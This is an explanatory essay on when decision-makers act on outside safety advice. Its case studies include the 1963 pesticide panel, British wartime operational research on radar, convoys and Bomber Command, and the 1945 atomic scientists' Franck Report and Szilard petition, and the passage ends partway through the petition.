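# How governments and AI developers receive and act on outside safety analysis

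## What outside safety advice is and how its effect can be judged

Outside safety advice is analysis of a danger that someone gives to a decision-maker without sharing the power to decide, so the recipient can ignore it. Physicists gave such advice to British air commanders in the Second World War. Commissions, which are temporary bodies that study one problem or event, advise governments after accidents. Advisory committees, which a government or company consults repeatedly, advise on medicines, weapons and pollution. More recently, external evaluators have begun to advise AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, by testing those models or examining the companies' safety practices.

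Decision-makers still have a reason to want such advice. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (2019), a chapter from the 1970s that Princeton University later put online, attributes the need to how information moves up a hierarchy. Each official can delete something and few can add anything, so the people at the top choose among options that their own subordinates prepared. An outsider with a secure job elsewhere can get around that filter, but decision-makers may not act on the advice. One explanation is that they accept advice mainly when they feel they are in trouble they cannot get out of alone. Other explanations focus on their interests, the adviser's access, or rules.

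### Who holds the power to decide

Pielke writes in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* (2023) that "advisors advise and decision-makers decide." Auditors have more power than advisors because they decide whether an organisation meets an existing standard, although its managers usually decide what to do about a bad result. Regulators can order changes, refuse a licence or take a product off the market. Until 1970, pesticides in the United States were regulated by the Department of Agriculture, which also promoted farming. The scientists who advised the president on pesticides could only object.

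Pielke adds that elected leaders have every right to reject advice, but that the public deserves to know what the advice was and why leaders did or did not follow it. A duty to respond is a rule that makes this compulsory. The recipient must answer, usually in public and by a deadline, but can still reject the advice.

The distinctions between advising, pressuring and governing are not always clear in practice. An adviser who is free to publish can embarrass a recipient into acting, and an adviser can also join the government. The physicist Frederick Lindemann was Winston Churchill's friend and informal scientific adviser in the 1930s, when Churchill was out of office, and sat in the Cabinet during the Second World War.

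### The stages advice passes through

| Stage | What happens if it goes well | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The decision-maker puts a question to outsiders | Nobody asks, or the question leaves out the danger |
| Access | The advisers get the documents, data and people they need | Officials withhold the facts |
| Hearing | The person who can act takes in the analysis | Staff filter it out, or the recipient removes the adviser |
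| Adoption | The decision-maker states that he accepts the recommendation | He rejects it openly |
| Implementation | The organisation makes the change | It accepts and then does not act |
| Effect | The change reduces the danger | The advice was wrong or came too late |

Policy scholars have used ladders like this for decades. *Knowledge in process?*, a study of epidemiology and local health policy, describes one that Knott and Wildavsky proposed in 1980, with seven rungs that run from an official receiving research to the research having an impact. That ladder begins when the research arrives, so it leaves out the questions nobody asked, which may be a large share of the failures. ASU News' *'No help wanted'* (2022) reports a talk in which John Alic argued that the modern American military has turned away from seriously considering outside expertise. If he is right, a count of rejected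 recommendations will miss much of the advice the military went without, because nobody made those recommendations.

*The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* describes an American case from the early 1960s that went through all six stages. In June 1962 *The New Yorker* began publishing Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on the damage that DDT and similar pesticides do to wildlife and perhaps to people. Richard Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, handed out copies at the committee's next meeting and urged an independent study. Some months later, after President Kennedy expressed concern, the committee's chairman, Jerome Wiesner, appointed a panel.

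The panel had poor access to the Department of Agriculture. One member recalled that its officials treated pesticide use as all or nothing and refused to discuss the merits and drawbacks of particular chemicals. While the panel was still sitting, the department told it of a plan to spray a persistent chemical, considerably more toxic than DDT, against a beetle in Norfolk, Virginia. The panel objected vigorously, but the department sprayed on schedule. The president, by contrast, kept asking how the report was coming along. The report set a goal of eliminating persistent toxic pesticides. When he released it on 15 May 1963, he announced that he had already asked the responsible agencies to carry out its recommendations.

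The panel's advice was thus adopted at once, but implementing it took much longer. The chapter credits this report, and a broader one two years later, with starting to turn federal policy away from mass eradication campaigns, but groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund needed roughly another decade to curb the commercial misuse of persistent pesticides. Any judgment of the panel's effect therefore depends on how many years after the report are counted.

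Advice can also be lost between stages. In 1960 a NASA report pointed out that the designers of a planned supersonic airliner's engines would have to limit take-off and landing noise, but officials had forgotten this by the time they chose the engines. An adviser can also be sidelined. Henry Tizard, who had led the British committee that backed radar, ended the war as president of an Oxford college. Snow (1960), a novelist and former scientist, described this in *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University* as a kind of high-level exile.

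### What it means to use advice

Researchers who study how officials use research usually sort the uses into instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. Several scholars developed this scheme, though researchers usually credit it to the American sociologist Carol Weiss. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* traces it from Weiss through Pelz to definitions by Beyer. Weiss's classic paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), had seven models, which *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies* lists.

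Instrumental use means that advice directly shapes a decision, as when a general moves his guns because a statistician has worked out a better layout. Conceptual use changes how people think about a problem without settling any one decision. The pesticide report had some of this effect, in that scientists who had been denouncing Carson began to argue with her evidence instead. In symbolic use, the decision-maker consults advisers to make a choice look sound but does not let their advice affect it, as when a minister who has already decided to build a dam appoints a panel to endorse it.

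Weiss also described a tactical model, in which officials cite research to delay a decision or deflect criticism. British ministers did something close to this in 1935. On Snow's account, they were tired of Churchill's attacks on the state of the country's defences, so they gave him a seat on a defence committee, where he would be better informed and, they hoped, less virulent in public.

Symbolic use is hard to detect. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for measuring the impact of research, notes that policy-makers may not admit to it or even know they are doing it. *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024) studies it indirectly in the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of about 30 scientists, engineers and executives whom the American president appoints. The study draws on archives and 19 interviews with former members. It treats private, autonomous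 deliberation and low publicity as signs of an instrumental role, and controlled deliberation and a glowing public image as signs of a symbolic one. It finds that the council played both roles, in a mix that changed from one presidency to the next. These signs are a reasonable but not very strong proxy, since a president can also ignore a committee that meets in private.

David Cash and co-authors, in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), proposed a different kind of test, for whether advice is likely to have any influence. Advice needs salience (it bears on a choice the recipient faces), credibility (the evidence and argument are technically sound) and legitimacy (the people affected think the process was fair and took account of their interests). Two National Academy of Sciences committees had reported on pesticides before Kennedy's panel did. Their reports were brief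 and undocumented, which is a failure of credibility, and several members of one committee had close ties to the manufacturers, which is a failure of legitimacy. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* says the government would probably have gone on relying on the reports if Carson had not written her book. This suggests a gap in the test, or at least in casual uses of it, because a recipient can be satisfied with advice that outsiders find weak.

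John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about the timing of policy change. Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as separate streams, each moving at its own pace. Occasionally they meet and open what he called a policy window, a short period in which an existing proposal can become policy. *Silent Spring* helped to open one, as concern about pesticides, scientists willing to review them and a president's attention came together within a few months.

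### A sense of predicament

A sense of predicament is a decision-maker's own recognition that he faces a serious problem his usual means do not solve. A commander who knows that a threat is grave but trusts his existing weapons has no sense of predicament, and neither does an official whose methods are failing on a problem he considers minor.

The danger outsiders see is distinct from the urgency officials feel, and so is public alarm. Looking back, Snow described Britain in 1934 as desperately defenceless against air attack. Yet Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* describes little sense of urgency in military circles that June, when A. P. Rowe, a member of the Air Ministry's scientific staff, started searching the files for work on early warning of aircraft. In 1962 and 1963, much of the American public was worried about pesticides, but the Department of Agriculture went on spraying.

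Britain's air defence in 1940 is a clearer example of genuine outside advice. According to the International Churchill Society (2022), General Pile, the head of Anti-Aircraft Command, admitted that his guns were not doing very well, and the physiologist A. V. Hill introduced him to the physicist Patrick Blackett. Early radar gave imprecise plots, but the gunnery computers needed precise visual data. Pile knew before Blackett's team advised him that his usual means had not solved this problem.

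That order of events matters because the idea can easily become circular. If the only sign that a minister felt himself in a predicament is that he took the advice, the predicament can't explain why he took it. The evidence has to predate the advice, in an admission, a diary or a request for help.

With that condition in place, the idea can be tested against the record. If it is right, whether recipients adopt a recommendation should depend on how they see their own situation, not on how large experts measure the danger to be. Recipients who refused a recommendation in a calm year should accept the same one once they see that their methods are failing. They should ask for help before anyone offers it, and open their files. Their interest should fade when the trouble passes, which would leave some accepted recommendations half carried out. The record would count against the idea if comfortable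 recipients often adopted recommendations, or if recipients who had already admitted they were stuck often refused them.

The effect of outside advice also depends on who feels a need for it. Kennedy was not getting sound advice on pesticides from his own departments and seems to have known it. The Department of Agriculture, which had to carry out much of what the panel recommended, felt no such need. This difference would explain why the recommendations were adopted quickly but implemented slowly, though a single case can't rule out other explanations.

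### Rival explanations

Recipients may take the advice that suits them. Szalai's thesis on the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military in the Cold War, argues that an idea "sounds right" to its audience to the extent that it fits their traditions and their beliefs about their own interests. If so, even a recipient in deep trouble will accept only the parts of a report that it finds agreeable.

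Whether advice is adopted may depend more on the adviser's mandate than on how the recipient feels. Most government science advisers work on small matters, such as the choice of materials for military equipment, and their advice threatens nobody's authority. On this view, adoption should fall as the question widens, whatever the recipient feels. But a narrow mandate can leave out relevant concerns. Pielke cites a British parliamentary report which found that science advice in the COVID-19 pandemic had stressed public health and neglected economics.

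Another possible explanation for why commanders take advice is the adviser's access to them. In a 1960 lecture, Blackett pointed to the growing intimacy between senior officers and government scientists in the mid-1930s, which the RAF Museum's *Journal 41* traces mainly to Tizard's air defence committee. An adviser with direct access to a commander can have influence even when the commander is not desperate. But the effects of access and desperation are hard to separate, since a commander in trouble may be the one who grants access.

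Rules can also lead organisations to respond to advice. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires an agency that runs an advisory committee to report each year on what it did in response to the committee's recommendations. The likely weakness is that officials may use advice just to satisfy a requirement. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* lists this as "imposed" use. If rules are the main cause of responses, responses should increase sharply when a rule takes effect, but the organisation's conduct may not change.

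*The Role of Science Advisory Boards in U.S. Federal Health Policy* (Fleisher, 2015) suggests another possible reason that advice is adopted. In case studies of two committees, one on AIDS relief and one on climate, Fleisher found that adoption depended on how the executive and Congress valued evidence-based policy and on the outlook of the agency's administrator. Two cases are not many, but a lasting respect for evidence could lead officials to adopt advice even when they don't feel they are in a predicament.

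Cases are informative when these explanations predict different responses, for instance when a recipient who admits to being in trouble gets unwelcome advice from a stranger and no rule requires an answer.

### Agreement is not influence

The existing figures, such as how many commission recommendations decision-makers adopted and how many committee votes they followed, measure agreement. Advice influences decision-makers only if it leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done, and they can agree with advice that had no such effect.

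Decision-makers often pick advisers who already think as they do. Presidents routinely chose science advisers with political views like their own, according to *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*. Significance's *From science to advice* says that post-war British officials favoured the zoologist Solly Zuckerman for his reliability and familiarity more than for his expertise in the subject, and saw him as in a way "tame". An adviser may have to work out whether officials want his advice or only the appearance of it. If they are using the advisory system to mislead the public, he faces a dilemma, because refusing to take part also deprives the government of his advice, according to *Advice and Dissent* (2019), the book that contains the Princeton chapter.

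Negotiation before publication has a similar result. *Public advocates, private advisors* records that Allan Bromley, who chaired the president's council under George H. W. Bush, sent its draft reports to Cabinet members for comment before settling the recommendations. A high rate of adoption after that could mean either that the council had persuaded the Cabinet in private or that it had dropped whatever the Cabinet disliked.

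The adviser and the recipient may also be reacting to the same evidence. After a bridge collapses, its owners and the commission that investigates it can both conclude that the bolts were too weak. The owners would then have replaced the bolts even without a report.

One common standard for judging whether advice had an effect is that a decision must be traceable to a specific piece of research. *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases used by global health organisations* applies this standard. It helps, but officials can cite a report for a decision they had already made. Better evidence is a dated plan that changed after the advice arrived, or a recipient who adopted something he had been resisting. The standard can also miss real effects, because advice that an official rejects may still change how he thinks about the next case.

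None of this shows whether the advice was good. During the war Lindemann, by then in the Cabinet and so no longer an outsider, circulated a paper with high estimates of what bombing working-class housing in Germany would achieve. The government adopted the policy. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reports Snow's account that the post-war bombing survey found the estimates ten times too high. Tizard and Blackett had found the mistake before the policy went ahead, though they put the overestimate at five or six times.

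## Scientists and military commanders in the Second World War

Blackett was already a leading figure in operational research when he disputed the government's bombing estimates in 1942. Civilian scientists in this field advised commanders on how to run military operations better. They used crews' logs, combat reports and photographs to work out how often a tactic succeeded and what losses it brought. According to HistoryNet, their questions ranged from the depth setting of bomb fuses to how aircrews used their binoculars. Thomas (2007) argues in *The heuristics of war* that they learned how military planners already reasoned and brought the discipline of their experiments to that reasoning, rather than trying to replace it with a scientific method of their own.

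During the war, Britain had groups of scientists with similar training working in several commands at once. The results differed a good deal, so comparing the commands is a useful way to test why commanders take advice.

### Air defence before 1940

The Royal Air Force first let scientists into its operations because it had no other way to detect approaching bombers early enough. In 1928 a committee of the services' scientific advisers had studied the problem, but it thought that only listening for the bombers had any hope of success, and its work stopped that November. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), credits H. E. Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, with pointing out in 1934 how primitive the warning system still was. The ministry then set up Tizard's committee. There had been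 little urgency in June 1934, but it grew quickly, and by the spring of 1935 Hitler was claiming that his air force had caught up with Britain's.

Radar experiments began in May 1935 with a first-year budget of £12,300. By the end of July the team could detect a known aircraft 39 miles away. But fighters still had to find the bombers, so from 1936 a group of officers at Biggin Hill airfield, with B. G. Dickins as their scientist, spent up to two years working out how to guide fighters from radar reports. Another team, from the radar research station at Bawdsey, studied how to combine readings from several stations. It found that the bearings were erratic, that the best basic method was to fix an aircraft's position from two range measurements, and that airmen with six months' practice read the radar screens better than the scientists did.

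In the summer of 1939 Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked for one of these teams to stay at his headquarters permanently, because only two or three officers in the whole air force understood the device on which his defence would depend. The war had not yet begun, so losses can't explain the request.

In January 1937 the Air Minister created a second committee, on air offence, with the same members and Tizard again as chair. It discussed bombs, guns and aerial gunnery, but it led to nothing like the Biggin Hill experiments before the war, and Bomber Command did not get a research section until September 1941. Since the advisers were the same, their quality can't explain the difference. The air force knew it could not stop enemy bombers, but it had not yet found out how badly its own would perform.

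### Coastal Command, the Admiralty and the convoy calculation

Blackett's work on anti-aircraft gunnery for General Pile gave him a reputation among commanders. HistoryNet credits it with cutting the number of shells fired for each German bomber hit from 20,000 to 4,000, though the gunners' radar also improved in those months. In March 1941 he moved to Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted submarines, and Pile complained that "they have stolen my magician." In January 1942 the Admiralty made him its director of naval operational research.

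One of the best-known changes at Coastal Command was to the depth charges that aircraft dropped on German submarines, or U-boats. Crews set them to explode about 100 feet down, assuming that a U-boat would see the aircraft coming and dive. The physicist E. J. Williams, who later succeeded Blackett there, realized that a U-boat with time to dive that deep also had time to turn away, so the crew no longer knew where it was. The crew had a good chance of hitting only a U-boat that was still at or near the surface, and a charge exploding at 100 feet would do it little harm. The command switched to much shallower settings, eventually about 25 feet. This advice was easy to take because it needed no new aircraft and took nothing away from anyone.

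The advice on convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing under naval escort, required much more. By late 1942 more than 100 U-boats were usually at sea in the Atlantic, according to the American naval history *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*. Blackett's group knew that more escorts reduced losses, and that about eight hours of air cover a day cut them by a third. But it was "by no means safe" to count on more air support to stop that autumn's "crippling ship losses", according to a passage reproduced in *May 1943* (MSW, 2020). The group therefore looked for something the navy could do quickly with the ships it had.

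It turned to the records of the previous two years and divided the convoys into those with fewer than forty ships and those with more. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the smaller convoys, averaging 32 ships, had lost 2.5 per cent of them, and the larger ones, averaging 54, had lost 1.1 per cent. That works out at about 0.8 of a ship per small convoy and 0.6 per large one. The number of ships lost hardly depended on the size of the convoy, so each ship was safer in a larger one.

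The statistics came before the explanation. In a review of Stephen Budiansky's book about Blackett, the Naval Submarine League relates that he tested the finding by asking himself how he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic, and that only afterwards did another analyst supply the geometry. Merchant ships fill the inside of a convoy and escorts guard its edge. If the ships keep the same spacing and the convoy keeps its shape, then

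area ∝ N and perimeter ∝ √N, where N is the number of ships.

Doubling the number of ships in a convoy multiplies its perimeter by √2, or about 1.41. If a convoy of 40 ships has 6 escorts, a convoy of 80 needs only about 8.5 to guard its perimeter as closely. Joining two convoys of 40 provides 12, so the navy can use the spare escorts to guard the convoy more closely or to hunt U-boats.

The argument also depends on losses per attack staying roughly constant as the convoy grows. A later American naval analysis, *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, explains why they should. A merchant ship about 140 yards long took up about 800 yards of its column, so a torpedo fired at random from the side had a chance of 140/800, or 17.5 per cent, of hitting a ship in each column it crossed. With a range of 5,000 yards it crossed about three columns, so its overall chance of a hit was 1 − (1 − 0.175)³,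 or about 44 per cent. Adding columns beyond that range did not raise the chance, because the torpedo could not reach them.

A larger convoy is only somewhat easier to spot. In the same analysis, the distance at which a U-boat detects a convoy grows roughly as the cube root of the number of ships. If the navy doubles the size of its convoys, it has half as many at sea, and each is visible from about 26 per cent further away. U-boats should then make about 63 per cent as many contacts as before. If they sink the same number of ships per contact, total losses fall by more than a third, even without counting the benefit of the spare escorts.

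The Americans checked this against 114 convoys that crossed one heavily attacked part of the North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column below is calculated from the midpoint of each size range.

| Ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate loss per ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

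These figures leave out stragglers, and the analysts admitted that the losses were too few to be statistically conclusive. The British figures have a similar weakness. Even if a convoy of 54 ships had been no more likely to meet U-boats than one of 32, constant losses per attack would have cut the loss rate from 2.5 per cent to about 1.5, but the recorded rate was 1.1. Luck, or some other difference between the convoys, probably made large convoys look even safer than they were, though it is much harder to doubt that they lost a smaller share of their ships.

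Blackett expected the Admiralty to be reluctant, according to Weapons and Warfare, and his unit kept gathering evidence. The navy had some good reasons to hesitate. Signals pass slowly down a very large convoy, and ships wait in port while it assembles. In one American example, moving from 30-ship to 90-ship convoys raises a ship's time in port from 15 days to 20 and its full cycle from 25 days to 30, so each ship delivers less cargo over time even if no U-boat appears.

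The Admiralty began to enlarge its convoys in the spring of 1943, some months after the search for quick measures began. As late as January, North Atlantic convoys had arrived with an average of only 33 ships and 6.9 escorts, according to the tables in *Convoys*. By the time the convoys began to grow, the crisis was almost over. Fisher, in *Numbers are Essential*, counts forty U-boats destroyed in May, against an average of fourteen a month from January to April, and the Germans conceded defeat in the North Atlantic at the end of May. Larger convoys can't have contributed much to that defeat, which historians attribute to several other causes. The advice was probably right, and the Admiralty took it, but it came too late to be tested in the worst months.

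### Bomber Command

Bomber Command's research section had most of what an adviser could want. It began with at least eight members in 1941 and grew to 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants by 1944. Dickins, the scientist from Biggin Hill, led the section and, according to the Air Ministry history, had direct access to the commander-in-chief at all times.

Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, worked in the section as a young mathematician and thought it had failed. In *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, he said that Dickins never told Sir Arthur Harris, who led the command from February 1942, anything Harris did not want to hear. Dyson called Dickins "useless" because the section existed to find out what was really happening and tell Harris what he was doing wrong. He also said that Blackett never visited, and that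 the command's secrecy worked mostly against people like Blackett rather than the Germans.

Dyson was describing events from more than fifty years earlier, and as a junior analyst he probably was not present when Dickins spoke to Harris. Harris wrote after the war that many problems would have remained insoluble without the section. That tribute isn't neutral evidence either, because it appears in the official history, which relies largely on the research sections' accounts of themselves.

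Harris did take some of the section's advice on bomber losses. In 1941 German controllers on the ground were guiding night fighters to individual bombers, and the scientists found that a raid lost fewer aircraft if the bombers arrived close together. They recommended at least 50 bombers an hour over the target, or 80 when the moon was high. Headquarters ordered this with some trepidation, and by the end of the war raids were ten times as dense.

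Before the raid on Cologne in May 1942, Harris asked how many of a thousand bombers would collide if they all crossed the target within an hour. The section had to answer at once. It knew roughly how many raids had taken place without a recorded collision and reasoned that collisions increase with the square of the concentration of aircraft, so it estimated no more than one collision an hour. One aircraft was lost to collision in the raid. A year later, Harris already doubted that pilots gained anything by swerving to avoid anti-aircraft fire. The section reported that they did not, and in May 1943 he told his groups that the practice was meaningless over a heavily defended target.

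This advice reduced losses, but it also gave Harris what he already wanted, more aircraft over the target and steadier bomb aiming. Other findings had less effect. The section compared the crews of missing aircraft and found that 29 per cent of the men in Halifax bombers survived as prisoners, but only 11 per cent of those in Lancasters. It suspected that the Lancaster's cramped interior and poor rear escape hatch were among the causes, and suggested that the authorities consider a new hatch in the rear floor.

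The section also concluded that many aircraft burned because a single bullet could ignite the vapour in a half-empty fuel tank. Filling the empty part of the tank with nitrogen would prevent this. Experimenters fired one incendiary round into each of two partly filled tanks, and both exploded, but the trials and discussions dragged on. In April 1943 Bomber Command demanded nitrogen systems for all its four-engined aircraft. The first aircraft fitted with one flew on operations a year later, with defects, and the work had made little progress by the end of the war. Bomber Command had accepted the advice, and the failure occurred in trials and production.

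The section did not study the biggest question, whether Bomber Command was attacking the right kinds of target, so it had no occasion to tell Harris that bombing cities might be a mistake. Dyson says that Blackett's groups were highly critical of what Bomber Command was doing. Dyson's complaint and Harris's gratitude are compatible if Harris welcomed advice on how to bomb and the section never advised him on whether he should be bombing cities.

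### The army and Schonland

The British army willingly employed scientists on radar and gunnery but did not want them to study battles. According to Copp (1994), in *Operation Research and 21 Army Group*, the directors of the army's branches opposed any interference in operations. An operational research group for the army belonged to the Ministry of Supply and had little direct connection to the army. When a section in Cairo proposed to study anti-tank guns, headquarters replied that this was possible only in the battle area, and that none of its officers except the commander-in-chief could go there. Another section, in Italy, wrote fifteen reports, twelve of them on artillery, but had no way to get local commanders to act on them.

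Late in 1943 Charles Ellis, the army's scientific adviser, asked General Montgomery whether he would like a small team of scientists to observe his battles. Montgomery reportedly answered, "I observe my own battles." But he did not veto the plan, and in 1944 the South African physicist Basil Schonland joined the headquarters of 21 Army Group, the force Montgomery led in the invasion of France.

Schonland described what he had learned in a 1951 memoir, published in 2006 as *Working with Montgomery*. He had been a signals officer in the First World War, and he thought a scientific adviser should have served in the military, preferably on campaign. He wrote that the adviser should be a brigadier, because the work would be almost impossible at any lower rank, and should eat with the other brigadiers until they called him by his first name. The adviser also had to work at the main headquarters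 to know what was going on. His main job was to make sure somebody acted on the researchers' recommendations. Schonland himself rarely saw Montgomery and worked through the chief of staff, Freddie de Guingand, who took responsibility for what followed.

This access was conditional. Schonland wrote that he and the researchers were there to serve the commander "and no one else". If they had sent a report on operations to the War Office without de Guingand's approval, they would have been sent home too. An adviser on those terms is barely an outsider, because he can tell his own commander that a tactic has failed but can't warn anyone else if the commander ignores him.

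Under this arrangement, headquarters did read the researchers' reports. After heavy bombers struck Caen in July 1944, two of the researchers found that the raid had made little difference to the ground battle that followed. Schonland took their report to de Guingand, and headquarters ordered the pair to study every later raid of that kind.

The air force was less receptive. In August 1944 it claimed that rocket-firing Typhoon aircraft had destroyed 89 German tanks at Mortain and probably another 56 tracked vehicles. When the army's researchers searched the battlefield, they found only 43 tanks, 7 of which showed signs of rocket strikes. The air force accepted the facts, but said in an official addendum that it would be wrong to base changes in weapons, tactics or doctrine on them. The army was keen to know the truth about air support, but the air force had a reputation to protect and had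 not asked the army to check its claims.

Even inside 21 Army Group, people disagreed about how much the advice had achieved. In their own history, the researchers complained that many of their ideas lay in reports nobody read. Schonland called this unnecessarily gloomy and said that many of the ideas had been adopted. First Canadian Army was receptive. After a study showed that its artillery had missed many targets in one large bombardment by far more than anyone had suspected, its senior artillery officer kept working closely with the scientists until the end of the war.

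### Wansbrough-Jones's conditions

In 1947 O. H. Wansbrough-Jones, a chemist who had become a scientific adviser to the British army, said that this kind of cooperation needs receptive leaders, scientists who know the service, and the stimulus of national need. The wartime commands offer at least a rough test of each condition.

National need explains why so much of this happened during the war, but not why commands differed, since they all faced the same need. Even when the country was in serious danger, a headquarters could see no reason to let scientists near the fighting. The army's section went to Cairo in the summer of 1942, after German and Italian forces had driven the British back deep into Egypt, and still could not get permission to study anti-tank guns.

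Knowledge of the service clearly helped. Blackett had been a naval officer and had fought in the 1916 naval battle of Jutland, and Schonland's experience made him acceptable to soldiers. But Dickins had worked with air force officers since 1936 and had studied bomber losses for a year before his section existed. If Dyson is right, Dickins still did not tell the service's commander what he needed to hear. Familiarity may even have made that harder, since Dickins would have known exactly which subjects were unwelcome.

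A leader's receptiveness comes closest to distinguishing the successes from the failures, provided that the evidence of it predates the advice. Dowding's request for a permanent team and Pile's admission that his guns were doing badly are both such evidence. Bomber Command is harder to classify because Harris's predecessor, Sir Richard Peirse, asked for its research section in August 1941, and Harris inherited it six months later.

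Bomber Command lost aircraft heavily throughout, so losses alone evidently did not make its commander, Harris, want to hear everything. One reason may be that losses meant different things to him and to the Admiralty. The Admiralty had to get ships across the Atlantic, so every sinking was a failure. Harris was trying to damage Germany, and he could accept losing bombers as long as he believed the bombing was working, which was hard to check from England. Despite heavy losses, he therefore lacked a sense of predicament, the recognition that his usual methods were not solving the problem.

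The events of 1941 support this reading. Photographs, rather than rising losses, shook confidence in the bombers. That summer Lindemann had a large set of photographs examined. According to the official history, only about a quarter of the bombers that claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. Churchill was greatly concerned, and Bomber Command began to improve its navigation. Under Harris it got a new radio navigation aid and hit its targets more often, which gave him grounds to think his methods were sound.

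By early 1944 German night fighters were getting into the long bomber streams and shooting down growing numbers of aircraft. The section had worried for some time that the raids were too predictable, and had written a memorandum recommending smaller forces and widely separated routes. Headquarters saw the value of this but did not want to change tactics until it was satisfied that the old ones no longer worked. Harris ordered the change only after several heavy losses. The loss rate then fell steadily, except on two raids in March, against Berlin and Nuremberg, when planners did not follow the new tactics.

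Harris did respond to losses here, but only after he had concluded that the existing tactics no longer worked, and he changed only the way he carried out the campaign. The section was partly to blame for the delay. It had never drawn the movements of the German fighters on its maps of each raid. According to the official history, headquarters would probably have understood the rising losses sooner if the section had done so.

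## Atomic scientists and the United States government, 1945–1954

Bomber Command's scientists had advised Harris on how to bomb more effectively, but in 1945 some of the scientists building the atomic bomb wanted to advise the American government on whether to use it at all. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the army's secret bomb programme, but had no say in what happened to the bomb once it was built. Between 1945 and 1949 they and their colleagues urged restraint three times: during the war against Japan, after it ended, and when the government considered building a hydrogen bomb.

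### The Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already tried in 1944 to persuade the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the war ended, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt told him he agreed, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea, according to CERN Courier. In September the two leaders signed a note that ruled it out. They also decided to put Bohr under surveillance.

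Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In the spring of 1945 he prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt on the danger of an arms race, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it. Szilard then got an appointment at the White House through acquaintances of Truman's in Kansas City, but Truman would not see him and sent him to James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State. *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Zachary Lerangis, Palladium, 2021) describes how Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me."

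By then the government had its own body for such questions. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had set up a temporary Interim Committee in May, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When the physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the project's laboratory in Chicago, seven scientists there, including Szilard, formed their own committee, led by James Franck.

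*The Franck Report* of 11 June (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. The basic physics was common knowledge, and the Soviet Union was so large that it very probably had uranium. Other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten. A bigger stockpile would not make Americans safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Without an international agreement, the only protection was to scatter the country's industry and population so widely that no 500 square miles were worth attacking.

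The committee's advice depended on whether an agreement was achievable. If it was, a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust it would require, so the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It might still use the bomb on Japan later, with their approval and perhaps after an ultimatum. If an agreement was not achievable, revealing the bomb would start an arms race immediately, so the United States would do better to put off even a demonstration while it extended its lead. The committee conceded that delay could hurt this effort if the public would not pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen. It did not favour an early, unannounced attack in either case.

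Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like. Stimson may never have read the report. Officials made Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped write it, alter it before he published it in 1946. On the original, a military censor had inked out a whole sentence and changed the bomb's stated power from a million times that of a German rocket to a thousand times.

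The Interim Committee took scientific advice from a panel of four physicists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. On 16 June, in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." After giving this opinion on military use, they added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

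The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, the Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June about using the bomb. But the committee concluded only that Truman should mention to the Soviets, at the Potsdam conference, that the United States was preparing a new kind of weapon. Truman mentioned it to Stalin in passing, without saying that it was atomic. The government thus diluted advice that did not fit its plans, even when the advice came from scientists it had chosen itself.

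### Szilard's petition

Szilard next tried to reach Truman with a petition. His first version, dated 3 July, asked the president not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago, and he rewrote it to win wider support, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 17 July and signed by Szilard and 69 others. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself before deciding.

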